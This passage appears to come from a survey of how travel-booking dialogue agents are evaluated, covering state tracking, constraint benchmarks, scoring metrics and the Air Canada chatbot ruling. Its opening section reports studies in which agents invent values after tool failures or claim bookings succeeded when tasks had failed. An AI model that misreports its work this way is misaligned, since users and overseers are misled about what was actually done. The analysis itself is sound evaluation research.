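Tests of newer models show fewer inventions after a clear error, but incomplete or misleading results can still lead to them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then returned an unusable result. Their 688 main test items covered internal company systems, including flight records. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a false value or a false excuse. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, the model gave one or the other in 45.3% of cases. However, the study counted repeating "[REDACTED]" as if it were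 the answer as a fabrication, though this would fool few users.

Sethi and colleagues found that empty results led to false answers in 8.1% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 34.3% for MultiWOZ, because they asked for values that should exist, such as an account balance. Reading missing data as "none" was therefore wrong, whereas in a hotel search it is usually correct. They also found that a short addition to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%.

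In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused faults in tasks that used files, databases and a local web server. DeepSeek-V4 gave a confident wrong answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. In a controlled comparison across four models, the rate of such answers was 35.2% when the agent received misleading partial data, 19.8% when it received a valid empty result and 16.0% when it received an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial.

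Many of these answers were faithful to what the tool had returned. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported the sum as total revenue. The total is false, but a tool result supports it, so it is not a hallucination as defined here. Neither is the claim by Elizabeth and colleagues' agent that there was only one option.

This study also has a denominator problem, which Kaynar and colleagues disclose. Of the 324 main runs meant to return partial data, the fault never occurred in 17, and in another 84 it changed nothing. The published rate of wrong answers for that fault, 38.3%, is calculated over all 324 runs. If every wrong answer came from the 223 runs with damaged data, the rate among those runs would be about 56%.

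*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the closest evidence on bookings themselves. It examined published runs of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The models failed 393 of 1,797 airline conversations, and in 45% of those failures, or about one airline conversation in ten, the agent's last message claimed success. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

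Not all of these are false commitments, because Advani applied the label when the task had failed and the closing message matched a list of phrases. An agent that booked the right flight but charged for the wrong number of bags could truthfully write that the flight "has been booked" and still receive the label. The list includes "has been" on its own, which would also match "it has been a pleasure". A human check confirmed 92 of 100 labels, so the loose wording seems to have caused few wrong labels, but the check doesn't show how many bookings were missing from the database.

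None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes an airline chatbot that misstated a refund rule to a customer. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website in November 2022 to look for a flight after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

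Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The tickets were real, so this was a false detail rather than a false booking. According to the decision, Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have used a language model. Moffatt could show the error with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the airline's own page, which gave the opposite rule.

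## Contradicting earlier turns

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted another page of the airline's website, but a booking agent can also contradict what was said earlier in the same conversation. To avoid this, it has to keep track of what the user asked for, what it has already offered, and which offer the user means by "the first one".

An agent's memory can fail in three ways. The agent may lose a value, as when the user asks for parking at the start and ten turns later the agent offers Birch Lodge, which has none. It may keep a value the user has replaced, for example by booking three nights after the user has settled for two. Or it may attach a value to the wrong option. For example, the agent offers Alder House and then Cedar Hotel, the user asks for the phone number of "the first one", and the agent gives Cedar Hotel's. Zhao and colleagues' class of inconsistencies doesn't separate these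 errors, and the first two can also show up as constraint violations.

Changing one value can make others out of date, even if the user never mentions them. In an example from *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), an agent changed a train ticket but left a linked reservation at 14:00, which the traveller could no longer reach in time. The plan still had a timing conflict after the user made corrections over three more turns.

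### Frame tracking

*ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) explains that an ordinary dialogue state is cumulative, meaning that at each turn the tracker applies the latest changes to the previous state. Overwriting old values works when a user has changed their mind, but not when they want to compare two options or go back to the first.

In Frames, El Asri and colleagues keep each option in a separate frame, which holds its constraints and the user's questions about it. Every conversation starts in frame 1. A new frame opens when the user changes a value that was already set, or when the wizard makes an offer or suggestion. Only the user can switch the active frame, by changing a value, taking up an offer or going back to an earlier option.

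Their main example uses fictional places:

1. The user asks for a trip from Caprica to Atlantis on 13 August 2016, for eight adults, with a budget of 1,700. These values go into frame 1.
2. The wizard finds nothing and asks whether the user would like an alternative. This isn't a specific offer, so frame 1 stays active.
3. The user proposes Neverland instead, for five adults, with a budget of 1,900. The departure city and date stay the same, but three values have changed, so frame 2 opens and becomes active.
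4. The wizard again finds nothing and asks about other dates. Frame 2 stays active.

Suppose the user now asks whether the larger budget would have covered the original trip. A tracker with frames can take the destination and party of eight from frame 1 and the budget from frame 2. An ordinary state would contain only Neverland, five adults and 1,900.

The annotations also record references between frames. In one conversation, a wizard offers a hotel called the Tropic with a business-class flight for $1,002.27 or an economy flight for $812.69. The hotel has its own frame, and each package has a frame that inherits the hotel's details. If the user replied "I'll take the Tropic", the agent would still have to ask which flight.

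In another conversation, the user considers the Regal Resort and then asks about Santos, which opens a new frame. The Santos trip leaves a day too early, so the wizard suggests going with the Regal Resort, and the user answers, "yeah. I will book it". The annotation switches back to the Regal Resort's frame. An agent that took "it" to mean the Santos trip, because that frame was still active, would book a trip the user had just ruled out.

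Schulz, Zumer and colleagues (2017), in *A Frame Tracking Model for Memory-Enhanced Dialogue Systems*, found that the active frame changed in 3,785 of the 10,407 user turns in this corpus (36%). In 787 of those turns, the user went back to something from before the wizard's latest message.

The frame-tracking task tests whether a program can follow these moves. At each user turn, the program receives all existing frames and correct labels for the user's latest message: its dialogue acts, slots and values. It has to predict whether the message opens a new frame and which frame or frames each act refers to. El Asri and colleagues define two scores:

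- **Frame identification** is the number of correct references divided by the number of references. A reference is correct only if the frame, the slot and the value all match the annotation.
- **Frame creation** is the number of turns with a correct prediction about whether a new frame opened, divided by the number of turns.

Their hand-written rules scored 0.24 on identification and 0.49 on creation, against 0.18 and 0.47 for random guessing. They concluded that simple rules were far from adequate.

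The creation scores are hard to interpret. The corpus has 19,986 turns and about 9,200 frames (an average of 6.71 per conversation), so a program that never predicted a new frame would be right in at least 54% of turns, more than the published 49%. The rules may have made predictions only for user turns, about 52% of the total, while the score was calculated over all turns. In that case the highest possible score would be 52%, and 49% would be a good result.

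Schulz and colleagues trained a neural network that chose the right frame for 76.4% of the slot values users mentioned. The hand-written rules chose the right frame for 61.3%, far above their earlier score of 0.24, so the two papers must count references differently. When a new value from the user changed the active frame, the network was correct only 52.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the rules. The network also couldn't distinguish between similar offers made in the same turn, such as the two Tropic packages.

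There appear to be no published frame-tracking results for current language models. Zhao and colleagues use Frames to measure whether simulated users reach their goals, which doesn't show whether the system picked the right frame. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) describes a counselling system in which a language model updates a set of frames. The model sometimes dropped earlier frames or added duplicates, so the developers wrote a program that merges only the model's changes into the old set.

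Current models can resolve some references of this kind. In a demonstration from *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a phone assistant worked out which of three call-blocking rules a user meant by "the middle one". But this is a single example chosen by the developers, and it doesn't involve booking.

### Joint goal accuracy

The usual score for an ordinary dialogue state is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every value in the predicted state is correct. Suppose the user in the hotel example accepts two nights because three turn out to be impossible. Tracker A never records the parking condition, while Tracker B gets everything right until the last turn, when it fails to replace three nights with two.

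| User turn | What changes in the correct state | Tracker A: values right | Tracker B: values right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | area = north, price range = cheap | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | parking = yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | people = 2, day = Friday, nights = 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | nights = 2 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All values | | 14 of 17 (82%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| Joint goal accuracy | | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

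Each tracker made one mistake. Tracker A scores much lower because its mistake came early and carried into every later state. But Tracker B's mistake is sure to produce a wrong booking, while Tracker A's does no harm if the agent happens to offer Alder House.

The score is strict because the agent searches and books with the whole state, and one wrong value can return the wrong hotels. It also falls quickly as slots are added. If a tracker gets each of six values right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole state is right only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. When Hudeček and Dušek found that ChatGPT got 13% of whole states right without examples, its F1 score for individual values was 0.40. (F1 combines the share of predicted values that are correct with the share of correct values found.)

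A correct dialogue state doesn't guarantee consistent replies, because it records what the user wants, not what the agent has said. In the Acorn exchange, the agent could call the guesthouse cheap in one turn and moderate in the next, and the state would still be scored as correct in every turn if it contained "cheap" and "north" throughout. Errors in MultiWOZ's labels can also cause a correct state to be scored as wrong.

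Finding a contradiction usually requires the rest of the conversation. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a consistency check on MultiWOZ fell from 91.6% to 79% when the check applied constraints locally instead of across the whole dialogue.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn to 15 language models. For comparison, they also gave the models each original instruction in one message, and all its pieces together in a list. They ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

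Scores were on average 39% lower when the pieces arrived over several turns. When the pieces came in one list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The test was lenient in one respect, since a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

None of the six tasks involved booking. The closest was writing calls to software tools, on which GPT-4o's score fell from 96.1 to 65.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.8 to 36.3.

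The models lost more consistency than ability. Laban and colleagues compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th) on the same instruction. Good runs scored 16% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the information and then relied on that first answer. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. A booking agent that does this might offer Birch Lodge before the user mentions parking, then keep recommending it afterwards.

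Forgetting explains only part of this. When the user repeated every piece of information in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it reached when given everything in a single list. The model had all the information both times, but with the final message its context also included its own earlier answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are at fault. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that closing this gap recovers much of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) identifies another cause in question answering, which is that splitting up a question changes what a search returns, even if the pieces keep its meaning. An agent that searches for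 hotels before it has heard every condition could have the same problem.

In Laban's experiment, the simulated user only added information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also had the user change details and switch tasks. They took existing problems with known answers, made each one the user's final request, and worked backwards to write the earlier turns. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent on 200 maths problems and 100 database questions. Each type of change occurred twice per conversation.

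| What the user does | Maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| States everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Changes details already given | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Switches to a related task | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 |

Changed details caused little trouble, so GPT-5.5 seems to have kept few of the old values. However, the scripts introduced changes with set phrases, and real users may signal them less clearly. Switching tasks caused far more trouble. Tack and colleagues give the example of a user who finds a restaurant and then wants to book it, which requires the agent to carry over the earlier conditions. But restaurants appear only as illustrations, and the experiment included no bookings.

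Tack and colleagues also tried restating the user's full current request at every turn. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. Similarly, when Hudeček and Dušek gave ChatGPT the correct state, many dialogues still failed.

### Tests with flights and travel plans

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) includes airline reservations and uses a simulated customer who changes goals during the conversation. Of its 315 tasks, 100 concern an airline. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%.

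An agent counts as "recovered" if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it made the right booking. Claude got 69.9% and GPT-4o got 59.5% on the benchmark's task score, which gives partial credit for correct actions, communication and following the rules.

Two newer tests ask agents to plan trips without booking them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, wrote 153 conversations with 570 user turns and kept a hidden list of the conditions in force at each turn:

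conditions now = (previous conditions + new ones) − cancelled or replaced ones

If the user cuts a stay from three nights to two, "two nights" replaces "three nights" in the list of conditions, and the parking condition stays. The request-fulfilment score measures whether the agent has incorporated the latest changes, and the intent-preservation score measures whether it still respects the remaining conditions. Failing to update a value is therefore scored separately from losing one that still applies.

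Among 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best intent-preservation score, 0.77, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.55. These scores probably overstate forgetting, because agents also appear to lose points for asking a question or giving up when they should have produced a plan. One Qwen3.5 model gave the right kind of response in 34% of turns and scored 0.10 on intent preservation, but the plans it did produce scored 0.72 on the user's explicit conditions.

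*TRIP-Bench*, by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the problem that Frames posed. In one of its hard sets, the agent develops two similar itineraries, and the user switches between them, undoes earlier changes or asks to merge the two. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning succeeded on none of these tasks under strict scoring and on 6% under loose scoring, which allows one broken user condition and up to two planning faults.

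Confusing the two itineraries can't explain all of these failures. The same model scored only 24% on the easy tasks under loose scoring, and between 6% and 10% on the other hard sets, which test long conversations, impossible requests and ambiguous wishes. Shen and colleagues score the whole plan, so their results may not distinguish an agent that mixed up the two hotels from one that chose an impossible train connection.

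## Breaking the user's constraints

An impossible train connection breaks a condition that few travellers would think to state. Zhao and colleagues call a condition implicit if the agent has to work it out from common sense, the order of events or another part of the trip. They call it explicit if the user states it or if it follows trivially from what the user says. Telling the two apart takes judgment. For example, they treat the need for a single room as explicit when the user mentions travelling alone, but someone travelling alone may want a double.

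Conditions also differ in how many bookings they involve:

| | Within one booking | Linking two bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The hotel must have free parking | The restaurant must be in the same area as the hotel |
| Implicit | The rooms must have enough beds for the party | Hotel check-in must follow the flight's arrival |

The agent can check whether a hotel has parking by reading one row of the hotel table. To check a condition that links two bookings, it needs values from both and must check again whenever either one changes.

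### How a condition gets lost

Sometimes the agent never records the condition, either because the model missed it or because the record has no field for it. The table in the hotel example has no column for noise, so the agent can't record a request for a quiet room. Zhao and colleagues' system matches the model's wording to the nearest value in the database and discards the condition if the similarity score is below 0.7. They acknowledge that this can lose conditions that don't fit the slots.

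The agent may also record a condition but leave it out of the query, for example by noting that the user wants parking and then searching only by area and price. Or it may pass on the condition in a form the database can't use. When Zhao and colleagues removed the matching step and passed on the conditions as encoded text, their system's success rate in simulated MultiWOZ conversations fell from 72.1% to 51.2%.

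When a user leaves a condition implicit, the agent may also infer the wrong thing. In a sample conversation from Zhao and colleagues, a user going to Cambridge on Wednesday morning mentions a visit to the botanic gardens. The system offers to book a hotel for Wednesday, though the user hasn't mentioned a hotel. It also gives the gardens' area as Bateman Street, which is an address, whereas areas in MultiWOZ are values such as "north". The paper presents both as successful inferences. The hotel guess did no harm because the system asked first and the user accepted, but if the user had been visiting only for the day, a system that booked without asking would have left them with an unwanted room.

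Finally, the agent may drop one of the user's conditions when no option meets them all. If Alder House were full, an agent might offer Cedar Hotel without mentioning that it costs more. The same offer would be fine if the agent pointed out the price and let the user decide.

### Missing conditions as a share of failures

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how often missing explicit and implicit conditions cause conversations to fail. They sampled 50 user goals each from MultiWOZ and Frames, collected 250 dialogues per dataset, and attributed each failed dialogue to a missing explicit or implicit condition. Systems trained only by trial and error did badly on both kinds. Systems built on language models had fewer explicit failures but remained unreliable on implicit conditions. The researchers' own system improved on both, most on Frames.

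It is unclear whether the 250 dialogues are per system or in total. Per system seems more likely, because the paper's other results are averages over five runs, and five runs of 50 goals would give 250. If 250 is the total, and the analysis covered the paper's own system and all six rivals, each system had only about 36 dialogues. The better systems might then have had around ten failures each, too few for a reliable breakdown. Even with 250 per system, there were only 50 different goals per dataset.

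The percentages are also shares of failures, not of dialogues. Two invented systems show why this matters:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 250 | 250 |
| Failed dialogues | 100 | 25 |
| Failures from a missing implicit condition | 40 | 15 |
| Share of failures | 40% | 60% |
| Share of dialogues | 16% | 6% |

The problem accounts for a larger share of System B's failures, but System B's users encounter it much less often. The real systems could show the same pattern because their failure rates differ widely. In the main MultiWOZ test, a system trained only by trial and error failed in 62% of simulated conversations, while the best version of Zhao and colleagues' system failed in 28%. If missing implicit conditions caused 40% of the failures in both, they would affect about 25% of conversations with the first system and 11% with the second.

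The paper describes a system as lowering both shares, which would be impossible if every failure had exactly one of the two causes, because the shares would then add up to 100%. Some failures must therefore have had both causes or neither, unless the charts show something other than shares of failures. An appendix calls the figures "failure rates". The shares also cannot be compared with the paper's separate count of constraint violations, which was 17% of all dialogues and included violations of rules set by the system, such as a requirement to ask for confirmation.

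### SQLWOZ and conditions that don't fit a slot

An ordinary slot holds one value, but people often want something more complicated. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SQLWOZ*, added four kinds of value to the slots of MultiWOZ:

| Kind of value | Example | Share of slots in user goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single | A hotel in the east | 52.1% |
| Multiple | A restaurant in the centre or the east | 12.8% |
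| Excluded | A hotel that is not expensive | 10.3% |
| Preferred | Thai food, or Vietnamese if there is no Thai | 12.4% |
| Conditional | A moderately priced hotel if it is in the centre, an expensive one if it is in the north | 12.4% |

The user in the hotel example also wants three nights, or two if three are impossible. An agent that books two nights without trying for three has broken this condition.

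SQLWOZ stores the dialogue state as a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. In one example, the user wants a restaurant in the centre or the east. It should be cheap or moderate if it is in the centre, but any price will do in the east. The condition becomes:

`(area='center' AND (price='moderate' OR price='cheap')) OR area='east'`

Separate lists of areas and prices would not work because they would rule out an expensive restaurant in the east, which the user would accept.

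Xu and colleagues argue that AND, OR and NOT are enough to express any requirement. This holds for rules that judge each restaurant separately, but preferences involve comparing restaurants. If a user prefers Thai food to Vietnamese, a Vietnamese restaurant is acceptable only when the database has no suitable Thai one. A simple `food='Thai' OR food='Vietnamese'` doesn't record which the user prefers. In one of their sample conversations, the agent handles a preference for German over British food by running a separate search for each.

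The dataset has 22,955 conversations, with GPT-4o playing both user and agent. About 93% involve at least one of the four new kinds of value, but conditions that link two domains make up only 2.7% of the slots.

Three older state trackers, built for ordinary slots, got between 55% and 58% of states right on MultiWOZ 2.1 but only 5% to 6% on SQLWOZ. A small Llama model trained to write SQL got 55% on SQLWOZ. Much of this gap comes from the format, because Xu and colleagues discarded the extra values to run the older trackers, and 74% of the turns with a database query involved at least one complex slot.

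Even models trained on the new format often wrote incorrect queries. The best of them, Qwen 3 8B, got 52.6% of searches right, compared with 78.0% of other calls. The test counts two queries as equal if they return the same results, so a query that leaves out a condition still passes when that condition doesn't change the results.

In live conversations with a simulated user, the same model made the correct reservation 55.7% of the time. Larger models with no training on the dataset did much worse on its hotel conversations, with DeepSeek-V3 at 14.6% and Llama 3.3 70B at 14.9%. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

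The agents may not be at fault for all of these failures. In the dataset, only 67.8% of the values in the user goals appear in the user's messages, partly because the simulated user stops once it has a suitable offer. Xu and colleagues trained the test's user simulator to do the same job, so it may also leave conditions unsaid. Of the values that users stated, 89.1% appeared in a query. Some of the omissions may be harmless, since an agent that finds a Thai restaurant doesn't need to search for Vietnamese ones.

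The scoring can also be too lenient because it builds on the rule used to filter the dataset, which requires a conversation to include at least one suitable venue from the search results. An agent could still pass after naming one suitable hotel and two that break the user's conditions.

### BOULDER and conditions that need reasoning

Other conditions are easy to record but take some working out. A user who wants the last train that arrives before sunset has given a clear condition, but the agent has to compare times to apply it. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested whether models handle such problems worse in conversation than on their own. Their benchmark, BOULDER, has 100 problems for each of eight tasks:

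- **Arithmetic:** the total price of a group's train tickets or hotel rooms.
- **Time:** the last suitable train, the average gap between trains, and which restaurants are open throughout a given period.
- **Space:** the distance between two venues, whether one lies north or south of another, and the shortest walking route.

Each problem comes in two main versions. One gives the model the question and the data in a single prompt. The other puts the question at the end of a travel conversation, with the same data in earlier tool results. The venues come from the MultiWOZ database, but Kartáč and colleagues generated opening hours for the restaurants. These hours make it possible to check a condition such as "open until 9 pm", which can't be checked with the original database.

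A language model extracts each answer from the reply, and fixed rules score the answer. In a human check of 5,760 replies, the extraction was right in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. Kartáč and colleagues corrected the results for the extraction errors.

Seven of the eight models scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored just over 0.70, often because it tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores fell substantially in conversation. The drop was generally larger for small models but was still significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

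The replies show several ways to break a condition the model has just read:

- Asked for the last train to arrive before sunset at 19:01, Qwen3 30B chose one arriving at 19:35.
- Asked for restaurants open for at least an hour in a certain period, Qwen3 235B looked for ones open "for at least a moment".
- Asked only about opening hours, Qwen3 30B limited its answer to moderately priced restaurants, a condition the user had never set.
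- Asked for somewhere open from 22:30 to 23:45, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested a restaurant that closed at 22:30 and offered to book a table.

In conversation, models often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards. Command A quoted £780 for a hotel stay, then listed rooms costing £240 and £600, which add up to £840. If the itemised prices are right, a user with an £800 limit who accepted the quote would have exceeded it.

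Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time to find the cause. Putting all the user's requests into one message raised scores, and removing the tools often did too. Adding earlier turns to the isolated problems lowered scores. Telling models to reason longer helped some of them, but a large gap remained.

Kartáč and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length before replying might do better, but did not test any because they considered them too slow and costly for this kind of conversation. The results also provide little evidence about systems that leave the calculations to ordinary software, because BOULDER deliberately provides no tools for solving the problems.

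The score for opening hours measures precision, the share of listed restaurants that are correct, so it can miss errors where a model leaves out a suitable restaurant. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a restaurant open from 09:30 to 22:30, wrongly claiming that it wasn't open for the whole period from 12:45 to 17:15. This mistake would not lower the model's precision if the restaurants it did list were correct.

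### Pass rates in travel planning

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. It checks each plan against up to five "hard" constraints that users state, such as budget and cuisine, and eight "commonsense" constraints that they leave unstated, such as observing a hotel's minimum stay. One of the eight requires everything in the plan to exist in the database, so the benchmark counts an invented restaurant as a constraint failure rather than as a separate kind of error.

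Xie and colleagues calculate two pass rates for each group of constraints:

- **Micro pass rate (per constraint):** constraints passed, added up over all plans, divided by the number that applied.
- **Macro pass rate (per plan):** plans that pass every constraint in the group, divided by all plans tested.

The final pass rate is the share of plans that pass every constraint in both groups. Suppose two agents each plan four trips with five constraints per trip:

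| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Per constraint | Per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Agent B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Both agents break three constraints, but Agent A's violations affect three trips and Agent B's affect only one. The per-plan rate is closer to what a traveller cares about, although it doesn't distinguish a trip with one small fault from an unusable one.

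The original results had a similar gap. When GPT-4-Turbo received all the necessary information, its plans met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of the plans met all of them. Its final pass rate was 4.4%, and 0.6% when it had to find the information itself.

These figures are out of date. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) says the benchmark was soon solved by methods that use a solver, a program that searches for a solution to formally stated constraints. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a final pass rate with GPT-4o of 91.1% on the 180 validation requests and 80.0% on the hardest ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so much of the improvement probably came from the surrounding software, which could revise a plan up to eight times.

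Published pass rates don't always have the same denominator. Xie and colleagues divide by all plans tested, including those the agent never delivered, but *ATLAS* (2025) defines the per-plan and final rates as shares of delivered plans. If an agent delivers 50 plans for 100 requests and 40 are correct, its final pass rate is 40% by Xie and colleagues' definition and 80% by the *ATLAS* definition. The two rates are equal for an agent that always delivers a plan.

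*TravelPlanner* gives the agent the whole request at once. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), FlexTravelBench instead adds constraints over two or three turns in 1,185 test cases. Most of these (756) add one "local" and one "global" constraint, with the local one first in half of them.

Chen and colleagues' multi-turn test includes newer models. It measured how well plans met the user's explicit constraints, counting only plans given when a plan was the right response. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.90, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.84 and GPT-5.4 0.81. The lowest of the 18 models scored 0.46.

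Gemini had the best score, with at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget. But 24% of its plans broke a transport requirement, 17% broke one about attractions and 10% broke one about meals. At most 76% of its plans therefore met every explicit constraint, or at most 49% if no plan contained more than one of these three kinds of error.

Gemini also had trouble applying new conditions after events outside the user's control, such as a change in the weather or a closure. It chose the right type of response about 90% of the time, but its request-fulfilment score fell to 0.60.

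Chen and colleagues also score preferences that follow from a traveller's profile, such as a relaxed pace for an older person. All 18 models scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on these, though their scores on explicit constraints varied widely. The agent can see the profile but not the thresholds used for scoring. For instance, a plan for a relaxed traveller gets full marks only if it has at most three attractions a day and activities end by 21:00. Chen and colleagues found pacing problems in 99% of Gemini's plans, but they describe their thresholds as coarse design choices that still need checking against real travellers' satisfaction.

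## Inform and Success on recorded conversations

Every automatic score depends on decisions like the one Chen and colleagues made about how many attractions make a day too busy for a relaxed traveller. Such decisions matter a great deal for Inform and Success, the standard scores on MultiWOZ, although papers often define each score in a single sentence.

The Inform rate is the share of recorded test conversations in which the venues the agent last offered satisfy the user goal. The corpus Success rate is the share that pass Inform and also give the user every fact the goal asks for, such as a phone number. (ConvLab, a toolkit for simulated conversations, uses the name Success for a different measure that also checks the bookings.)

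Researchers usually report BLEU as well, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences a reply shares with the wizard's reply at the same point. The combined score puts all three into one number:

combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

*ESAinsTOD* (2026) credits this formula to 2019 work by Mehri and colleagues. A one-point gain in BLEU counts as much as a one-point gain in both Inform and Success.

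To produce these scores, a tester replays recorded conversations. The agent reads the real user's first message and replies, then receives the real user's second message, regardless of what it replied. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also replaced their system's earlier replies with the wizard's when they scored it in *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*. Baidya and colleagues did the same with tool-calling agents, so that agent and human faced identical situations. With the replies replaced, a bad offer the agent makes in the second turn is gone from the conversation by the third.

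### Scoring one conversation

Before scoring, names and values in the agent's replies have to be replaced with placeholders, a step called delexicalisation. For example, "Alder House has free parking" becomes "`[name]` has free parking". Hudeček and Dušek told their language models to write the placeholders directly. They say this makes the task simpler for the model and allows the results to be compared with earlier work.

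In the hotel example, the user goal asks for a cheap hotel in the north with parking, its phone number and a booking reference. A scoring script works through the conversation as follows:

1. The agent replies that `[name]` is cheap and has free parking. The script counts the placeholder as an offer.
2. The script takes the dialogue state at that turn, which is `area = north, price range = cheap, parking = yes`.
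3. It queries the database with this state and stores the result, Alder House, as the offered set. A later offer of a different hotel would replace it.
4. At the end, it runs a second query with the conditions in the user goal. The result, the goal set, is also Alder House.
5. The two sets match, so the conversation passes Inform. If the goal also included a restaurant or a train, the conversation would have to pass there too.
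6. The script looks for `[phone]` and `[reference]` in the agent's replies. Both are there, so the conversation passes Success.

The script uses the state to infer what the agent offered, and never reads the name of the hotel. This method relies on the reply and the state agreeing. The table shows the results when they differ.

| What the agent does, with everything else correct | Result for the traveller | Inform | Success |
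|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the non-existent Elm Court, scored as `[name]` | No such hotel | Pass | Pass |
| Gives a false phone number, scored as `[phone]` | Can't reach the hotel | Pass | Pass |
| Gives a reference without booking, scored as `[reference]` | No room | Pass | Pass |
| Loses the parking condition and offers Birch Lodge | Nowhere to park | Depends on the script | Depends on the script |
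| Writes "Alder House" in full, where the script expects a placeholder | A correct answer | Fail | Fail |

Delexicalisation made sense for older systems that wrote only placeholders and left other software to fill them in from the database. Such a system could offer the wrong hotel but could not make one up. A language model that writes complete sentences can. If it writes placeholders for the test, the invented name never appears. If a program converts its sentences instead and recognises only names from the database, it would leave an invented name such as "Elm Court" in the text, and the script would find no offer. The conversation might then fail, but it would score the same as if the agent had offered nothing.

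The problem in the third row of the table is hard to fix within MultiWOZ. The database doesn't record which rooms are free, so a script can't use it to tell a justified confirmation from a false one.

### A user who cannot answer back

A recorded user also can't object to a poor offer or answer a question the wizard never asked. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) includes an example. The user wants a moderately priced two-star hotel, and the agent shows a table containing Lovell Lodge and the Ashley Hotel. In the next recorded message, written in reply to a wizard, the user chooses the Ashley and asks for its address. The agent answers that the dialogue is over and wishes the user a great day, leaving two recorded messages unused.

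The address was in the table, so the user had the information. A real person would still have found the reply odd and might have asked again.

The recording can also help an agent that has made a mistake. Suppose the agent had offered a third hotel that didn't meet the user's conditions. The recorded user would still have named the Ashley in the next message, and the agent could have copied that name into its state and searched again. The second search would have replaced the bad offer, and the script would have scored only the correction, which came from the wizard.

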